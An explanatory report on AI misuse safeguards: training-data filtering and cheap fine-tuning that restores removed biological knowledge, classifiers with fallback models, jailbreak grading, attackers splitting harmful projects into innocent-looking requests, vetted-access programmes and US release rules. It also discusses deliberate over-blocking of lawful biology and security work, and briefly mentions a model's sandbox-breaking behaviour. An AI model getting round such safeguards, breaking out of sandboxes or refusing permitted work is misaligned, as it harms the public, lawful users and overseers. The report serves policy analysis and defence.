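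A smaller experiment with a bilingual model tested how well confinement works when some of the text is unlabelled. The team trained models on simple stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Confinement probably does better because once the reserved group handles most of the Spanish, new Spanish text mainly changes that group, even without a label.

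A second advantage is that one training run gives the developer two models. The developer could offer the version with the reserved group to vetted virologists and the version without it to everyone else. It could also publish only the version without the reserved group, though the table shows how quickly a determined downloader could restore the missing knowledge.

These were very small models, and the team measured only how well they predicted text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) has since reported tests of a related method on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest about 20 times the size of Shilov's. The researchers gave several hazardous subjects their own modules, which the developer can switch on or off separately. They found evidence that one such model can replace several models, each trained with a different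 subject filtered out. They call the work preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not applied the method to its production models.

AE Studio, the research company behind the project, says in a press release that simulated attackers failed to train the missing knowledge back in. The strength of this evidence depends on how long they tried, because Shilov's model recovered only after a while.

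### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do or designing new proteins. These models are usually open-weight and much smaller than a leading chatbot, so outsiders can retrain them with little computing power. Developers have relied on filtering the training data to keep them safe. Evo 2's developers, for example, trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

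Maiwald and colleagues report that an earlier team fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the viral genomes that had been filtered out of its training data, which improved several of its dual-use abilities. The team could not tell how much ability the filter had removed, or what share of it fine-tuning had restored, because no one had trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses left in.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, filled this gap with a different family of models, ESM-2, which learns from proteins. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the team compared each ranking with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while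 the filtered model's improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two versions improved by almost the same amount.

Much of that average came from one family, the retroviruses. For the largest filtered model, this was the only family in which the team could be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse, and predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Losses tended to be larger for families that the unfiltered model predicted better, at least when the team measured how well the larger models predicted the sequences themselves. An average over all viruses can therefore hide how little filtering affects predictions for a particular virus.

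The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, for $47 to $79. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the protein sequences, but most of the relevant ones are already public.

The results give more support to controls on data than to filtering alone. A model trained without data on one family of viruses did not learn much about it from other families, so anyone who wanted to restore the ability would need data on that family. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) call for such controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed a related appeal. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by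 how much they could contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on them, and proposes technical restrictions for each level. The controls would cover an estimated 1 per cent of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with one of the proposal's authors.

Such levels can do little about data already on the internet. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are public. The proposal is therefore more useful for measurements that laboratories have yet to make, where it could matter a good deal. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Where data are scarce, whoever holds them has some control over what models can learn.

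New data are also what researchers need most in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, such as studies of how mutations affected how well it entered cells and evaded antibodies. Vaccine developers needed that work quickly. Graded access could give it to them if somebody could approve thousands of scientists within days.

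Restricting the data would not settle who may use the finished models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also proposes tiers for the models, with user checks that depend on the tool's risk.

### Facts come out more easily than skills

O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation for why filtering worked for them when other teams had less success filtering out toxic language. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns each one from a small number of documents. A tendency, such as using abusive language, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so removing documents does less to prevent it.

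The same reasoning suggests that filtering will work less well on skills. If a developer removed every description of Log4Shell from the training data, a model that reads code well could still find the flaw in the code. That skill comes from a very large amount of ordinary programming text, which the developer can't remove without ruining the model's ability to program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accordingly lists offensive hacking and defensive security as capabilities that filtering may be unable to separate.

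Filtering therefore suits biology better than cyber, although biology needs skills too. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models gave beginners wrong sequences and reagents. These were factual errors, and filtering could cause a better model to keep making them. It would not remove the ability to plan an experiment or work out why one failed, and an expert who already knows the facts might want that kind of help.

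No one has yet decisively tested this distinction. A developer could test it for cyber by training two large models that differ only in whether their training data included attack code and accounts of break-ins. The distinction would be refuted for cyber if the filtered model wrote and repaired software just as well but did far worse on AISI's test networks, even after some fine-tuning, because that would show that attack skill is separable from general software skill. Claude Opus 4.6 could fix flaws but rarely exploit them, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

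In biology, the distinction would fail if a strong model could work out the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn. Maiwald and colleagues saw a limited version of this. When they fine-tuned a filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed clearly ahead.

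*Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Roland's method, covers the harder case of a model that keeps learning after its release. One answer is that, after removal, such a model would at least have to take in millions of tokens of virology to regain the knowledge. How much this would slow an actual attempt is unknown, because experiments so far have measured text prediction, test questions and protein predictions. A trial like Hong's could measure this delay by giving beginners either a filtered or an unfiltered version of the same strong model.

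## Can a hosted model withhold weapons help and keep the rest?

A developer that can't remove attacking skills from a model without ruining its ability to program can leave them in, host the model itself and withhold harmful answers. This works well against people who ask openly for help with an attack. It also blocks a good deal of lawful work, because harmful requests are rare and many look like ordinary ones.

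### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic protects the public version at several points:

1. In training, the model learns to decline dangerous requests.
2. During a conversation, *classifiers* check what passes. These are smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests and answers. Fable 5's cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities.
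3. When a classifier blocks Fable 5, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.
4. Afterwards, Anthropic can search the traffic for misuse. It keeps requests and answers for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.
5. People whose lawful work the classifiers block can prove who they are and apply for looser safeguards.

Fable 5 would normally have reviewed the programmer's hospital booking software for code quality. But Anthropic chose to block ambiguous tasks, including finding vulnerabilities, so the classifiers would have sent her second request and the two after it to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and would presumably have refused to steal the patient records.

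The fallback makes mistaken blocks less harmful, since a lawful user still gets a decent answer. A blocked attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given him anyway. If the baseline in the uplift formula includes Opus 4.8, a successful block reduces Fable 5's uplift to zero. The provider is withholding the difference in capability between the two models, which shrinks whenever it upgrades the fallback. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.

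When Anthropic tested Fable 5 without trying to evade its classifiers, they stopped the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. An outside partner sent it single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. It complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public *jailbreaks* (ways of prompting that get a model past its safeguards). A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test, so a patient attacker might get further.

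A week before the launch, when it expanded access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. At launch, it said its safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so the work may have been finished shortly before release. Outsiders had little time to check the safeguards.

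The model's other abilities remain largely intact. More than 95 per cent of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Fable and Mythos share a model, so a difference between their scores mostly reflects the safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives 55.8 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6 and 75.3 per cent for the next versions. These averages hide an uneven loss, because biologists and security testers may trigger the safeguards repeatedly while accountants may never encounter them.

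### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Requests about computer security range from clearly harmless through ambiguous to clearly harmful. Classifiers make mistakes, so one set to block only the ambiguous and harmful requests would let through some harmful ones that look innocent. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary closer to the harmless end and knowingly blocks some requests that are probably benign. It calls this extra blocked range the *safety margin*, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

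The margin also gives Anthropic a way to grade jailbreaks by how far they reach:

- A *minor* jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but only from the safety margin or sometimes from the ambiguous tasks next to it.
- A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Universal jailbreaks are the most serious kind because an attacker who finds one can use it for every later step of an attack. Anthropic thinks ruling them out is probably impossible, and aims to make finding them take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

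By 30 June, Anthropic had judged every reported Fable 5 jailbreak to be minor, including the one from Amazon researchers that led to a US export order on both models and to a further classifier. But this scheme relies on the provider to decide where the margin ends. If Anthropic has mistakenly put a dangerous task inside the margin, a jailbreak that unlocks it will look minor. Anthropic is developing a draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that relies less on the provider's boundary. Besides the comparison with existing tools, it covers how many offensive tasks the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

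### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly stop innocent people if hardly anyone is guilty. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of benign ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests. It also blocks 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of its alarms that are right is

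$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 per cent.

A safety margin reduces misses but makes this ratio worse. Suppose a wider margin raises the catch rate to 99.9 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. Over ten million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, it stops 9 more harmful requests and blocks about 400,000 more benign ones, or some 44,000 for each extra catch. Few people would accept that trade-off to stop a crude phishing email, but many would accept it to stop help with a pandemic virus, especially if each blocked user still gets an answer from a good older model.

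A provider can improve the ratio by checking twice. In the first example, a slower second check might clear 99 per cent of the benign alarms and keep 95 per cent of the harmful ones. This would leave about 94 harmful requests and 100 benign ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second check helps this much only if it uses information the first one lacked, such as the rest of the conversation. Otherwise it tends to repeat the first check's mistakes.

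The launch figures for Fable 5 are not enough to calculate the real ratio. They show that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but not how many of those sessions were harmful.

### A narrow classifier for nuclear weapons

Withholding weapons help while keeping the rest is easier when the dangerous subject is narrow and few lawful subjects are close to it, as with nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that Anthropic had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

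NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level the company could access. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, so that it did not have to share users' conversations and the agency did not have to share its secrets. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

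Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. If $h$ is the share of harmful prompts, and the only errors were the 5.2 per cent of them that the classifier missed, then

$$1 - 0.052h = 0.962, \quad \text{so} \quad h \approx 0.73.$$

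Nearly three quarters of the roughly 300 test prompts were harmful, whereas such requests are very rare in real traffic. Only about 80 prompts were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of benign prompts would still flag none of those 80 about one time in twenty. The test is therefore much stronger evidence for the detection rate than for the absence of false alarms.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

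Even a 4 per cent false-alarm rate would produce a manageable number of false alarms on nuclear subjects, because it applies only to lawful conversations about them, and there are few of those. Lawful conversations about biology are too common for the same to be true there.

### What the margin costs scientists and defenders

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5 it blocked almost all biology questions and most chemistry questions, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. The same skill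 could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The text of a request often doesn't show whether a person wants help with a weapon or with legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

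Researchers objected at once to having their questions rerouted. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash made sharper by Anthropic's promotion of the model for drug discovery. Whether the broad block was worth it depends on how many people try to misuse such a model, and the evidence on that is thin. In September, Anthropic said it had found cases in which its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons, but Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, notes that the claim met some scepticism.

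Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks three times. On 7 August it retrained the biology classifier to allow everyday health questions, teaching and more clinical work, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, could find software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, and users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 in November reduced cyber blocks by about another 60 per cent and biology blocks by 40 per cent.

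If these reductions compound, Fable 5.2 produces about 16 per cent as many cyber blocks as Fable 5 did before September, and about 9 per cent as many biology blocks as it did at launch. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and at different times.

Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. This is plausible for biology, where the August update mostly let through questions that were never dangerous. In cyber, part of the drop came from a policy change. Anthropic decided to permit the kind of help the hospital programmer asks for in the second request, so Fable 5.1 now also gives it to an attacker looking for a flaw in somebody else's source code.

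Defenders still lose some tools. Fable 5.1 redirects requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of *binaries*, which are compiled programs without readable source code. Many organisations have only the binaries of the software they buy, so they cannot use the public model to check it for flaws. SecurityWeek reported the same three restrictions on Opus 5, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5 had.

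### Letting vetted users through

If a request does not reveal its purpose, the provider can ask for evidence about the person who sent it. A practitioner writing in AppSec Santa (2026) says Claude blocked his security research one morning. He says his skills and purpose had not changed by that afternoon, when Anthropic knew who he was and approved him as a verified researcher.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations it had picked itself, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the recipients as large technology and security firms, a bank and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project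 Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Since October, security teams have been able to apply to a three-tier programme, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest tier.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. At the end of April it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. It had announced a special access programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025.

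| Programme | Who can qualify | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security staff, open-source maintainers, bug hunters and individual researchers | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and in-house or government attack teams, up to 75 users each | Writing exploits and testing systems with permission |
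| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals | Professional biology research, with all other safeguards in place |
| OpenAI, trusted access for cyber | Verified defenders | Code review and patch checking with GPT-5.5, authorised penetration testing with GPT-5.5-Cyber |
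| OpenAI, special access for biology | Vetted institutions in biodefence and the life sciences | A less restricted version of GPT-5 |

Anthropic's programmes grant access by subject as well as by person. An approved virologist can get help with virology but is still blocked from getting help with writing exploits. Anthropic does this by switching classifiers off for particular accounts. Selective gradient masking and Roland's modules might one day build the same separation into the weights.

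The checks become stricter as the help becomes more dangerous. An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back in about two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs an accreditation, a recent credit for finding a published flaw, or similar proof. Otherwise it must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic also requires security controls such as multi-factor authentication, because anyone who takes over a verified account gains its permissions.

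This gives providers considerable power over who can defend themselves well. A competent testing firm doesn't qualify for Red Team Access if it was founded six months ago and has no accreditation or published findings. In September, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in a field where firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure.

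Some of this pressure eases if the provider sells a finished service instead of open access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that business customers can use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest patches, without joining the verification programme. The product's design limits what customers can get out of the model, so Anthropic has less need to know their intentions.

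### Harm in small pieces

An attacker who expects a classifier can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier that checks each message separately may not flag any of them, because the harm lies in the combination.

Monitoring across conversations catches some misuse that a single check misses. Suppose an attacker splits a project into 20 requests, each with a 5 per cent chance of being flagged, while an ordinary user sends 20 requests, each with a 1 per cent chance. If the flags are independent, the attacker has about a 7.5 per cent chance of collecting three or more, against 0.1 per cent for the ordinary user. Three flags are therefore much stronger evidence of an attacker than one, but more than nine in ten such attackers would collect fewer than three.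 A lawful virologist might quickly reach three because her flags all have the same cause, her work. Monitoring therefore works better when the provider also knows who its users are.

The method also needs a record of past traffic, which is partly why Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule. Businesses with confidential data dislike the rule. Anthropic is developing a system that runs the monitoring on data stored under the customer's control. Until that is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which leaves Anthropic no stored traffic to search later. A provider also cannot see the pieces of a project that an attacker sends to its competitors or to a model on the attacker's own computer.

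All these safeguards depend on the provider running the model, so none of them binds someone who holds the weights.

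## What do rules on releasing models single out?

Rules on releasing models differ in how they assess the danger of misuse. Some are based on the amount of computing used to train the model. Others are based on what the model can do in tests, or on how much uplift it would give someone trying to build a weapon. Developers' own policies usually also require that safeguards be strong enough before release.

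These measures can give different results for the same model. A very large model may contain little information about pathogens because its developer filtered the training data, while a much smaller one trained on genomes may contain a good deal.

### What developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. *High* capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and *Critical* capability could introduce unprecedented ones. The detailed definitions differ by subject. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. The table paraphrases OpenAI's wording of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

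| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Defined by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a threat without human intervention | Uplift in the first case, capability in the second |
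| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Mostly capability |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Capability |
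| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Uplift |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help stronger actors, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, to do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift |
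| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift |

Most of the biological thresholds refer to a person the model helps, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer only to the model and its targets. This fits the evidence that a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, whereas making a biological weapon still requires a person in the laboratory.

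Uplift is harder to test than capability. Measuring it directly in biology requires a trial like Hong's, so a developer about to launch a model will often have to estimate uplift from question tests and expert opinion, which mainly provide evidence about capability. Anthropic's word "significantly" also does not specify which tools the comparison includes.

Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" takes in more than a person's chance of success. In its simplest form, it is

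$$\Delta H = N_1 p_1 D_1 - N_0 p_0 D_0,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the chance that each succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success, with the model (1) and without it (0). Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a year with a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 60 and the chance of success to 5 per cent, the expected damage is $150 million. An attacker's chance has risen by only 3 percentage points, but society faces $130 million more in expected damage. These figures are invented, and real estimates of $N$ would be mostly guesswork, since nobody knows how many people would try.

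### What happens when a model crosses the line

A developer can release a model that crosses one of these thresholds if the safeguards it then needs are strong enough. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

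The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes what OpenAI must do when a model reaches the High threshold in each category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and, before an external launch, add safeguards against misuse. In cyber, it probably must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour when using it widely inside the company. For a model that speeds up AI research, only security controls are required. The commentary adds that the framework had not yet specified what OpenAI must do at the Critical threshold.

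Two OpenAI models from 2026 fell on opposite sides of the Critical threshold for cyber. In June, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below it. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* describes tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, in which Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete working one by itself. The placement matches the threshold's wording, which requires success without human intervention. But a skilled attacker could supply the missing step, and the threshold does not count how much Sol would improve that attacker's chances. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and gave this as part of the reason for stronger safeguards and a phased launch.

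Six weeks later, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. In September the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level. The rating did not stop the release, so judging how safe the release was requires looking at the safeguards.

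For Sol, OpenAI cited as evidence how much effort it put into attacking its own safeguards. It used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The figure measures how hard OpenAI looked, but outsiders would also need to know what it found and how much it missed.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has really changed, and to announce the adjustment. The requirements can therefore change with competitors' releases, even though the framework's biological threshold compares models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

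### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its developer has to assess how dangerous the model could become if someone tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, a procedure they called *malicious fine-tuning*.

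OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below High in both subjects, and with open-weight models that anyone could already download, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than o3. Compared with the open-weight models, it may have slightly raised the level of biological capability available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

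The comparison with o3 used a fixed threshold, while the comparison with other open-weight models measured marginal risk, so the two could have led to different conclusions. If gpt-oss had exceeded the High level but only matched a competitor's open model, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the competitor's release made its own acceptable. If every developer decided that it did, risk could build up through small increases, with each release raising the baseline for the next.

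The test is a good model for others because it measured the version an attacker might build instead of the safety-trained version OpenAI released. But it compared the abilities of models, so it did not measure how much more people could do with gpt-oss. It also depends on OpenAI's researchers having been better at this training than a later attacker will be. They had considerable expertise and computing power, but an attacker can use techniques and tools that appear years after the release.

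### The US order of 2 June 2026

The American government started by singling out models based only on their measured cyber capabilities. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model is a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

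The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can together choose the partners that get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

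The order expressly does not authorise a licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

The order's threshold concerns cyber capability, so its wording would not cover a model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking. The wording also makes no allowance for safeguards, so a model could qualify because of abilities that are blocked in its public version.

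Government testing had begun earlier. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported in May that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached voluntary agreements with the three companies, which built on its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. The order moved the central decision from CAISI, a civilian centre, to an intelligence agency.

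The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that secret criteria leave developers unable to know in advance whether a model qualifies. Publishing the test's tasks could let developers train for them and might reveal which attacks the government fears. But secrecy makes it harder for companies to plan launches, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the threshold evenly. Ropes & Gray also expects that a voluntary scheme could become a standard that companies cannot easily ignore. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, companies might feel pressure to join because staying out could put them at a disadvantage for government contracts and early access to other developers' models.

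### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The US government intervened in a model release before officials had finished the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

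OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The restriction covered all three models in the family, including Terra, which performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5, and the cheaper Luna. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but the criteria for approval were unclear. OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders as well as everyone else.

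The restriction lasted 13 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* reports that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI ran additional tests. *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) gives the launch date as 9 July.

Nobody outside the process can say which property of GPT-5.6 led to the request. OpenAI had placed even Sol below Critical, and the NSA's threshold was not due for another month. The restriction covered all three models, which suggests that officials were controlling a product launch rather than a particular dangerous ability, though they may just have wanted time to test before making finer distinctions. Although OpenAI formally volunteered, it waited for a department to approve the launch, which is hard to distinguish from requiring a licence.

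### The framework since August

The White House finished the framework by its deadline but has not published it. The framework is unclassified, but the tests and thresholds are classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials presented the framework to a few companies on 4 August. Those at the meeting agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

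Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on that meeting reported a definition that differs from the order's. Under it, a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework leaves out open models and does not restrict them after release. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and "national security risk" could include biology, which the order's cyber test does not cover.

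Excluding open models from review is awkward if the purpose is to catch dangerous models before they spread. A developer cannot recall published weights, so a review before release would be worth more for an open model than for a hosted one. But the administration had other aims. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than competition from Chinese models. The strongest open models are often Chinese, and their developers would have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

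Some developers of open models are unhappy about being left out. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models because those look government-approved. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the rules to open-weight models.

During the 30-day review, a participating developer would also keep the model in a high-security environment, log access and limit its own employees' use of it. These restrictions would address a danger that most release rules overlook, which is that a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. They would also make companies reluctant to submit a model early, and officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible.

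By late August the NSA was seeking wide participation. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. In September, developers still had no settled definition of a covered model. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one source paraphrased the government's position as "you know what I mean". The White House testing framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the text was still unpublished.

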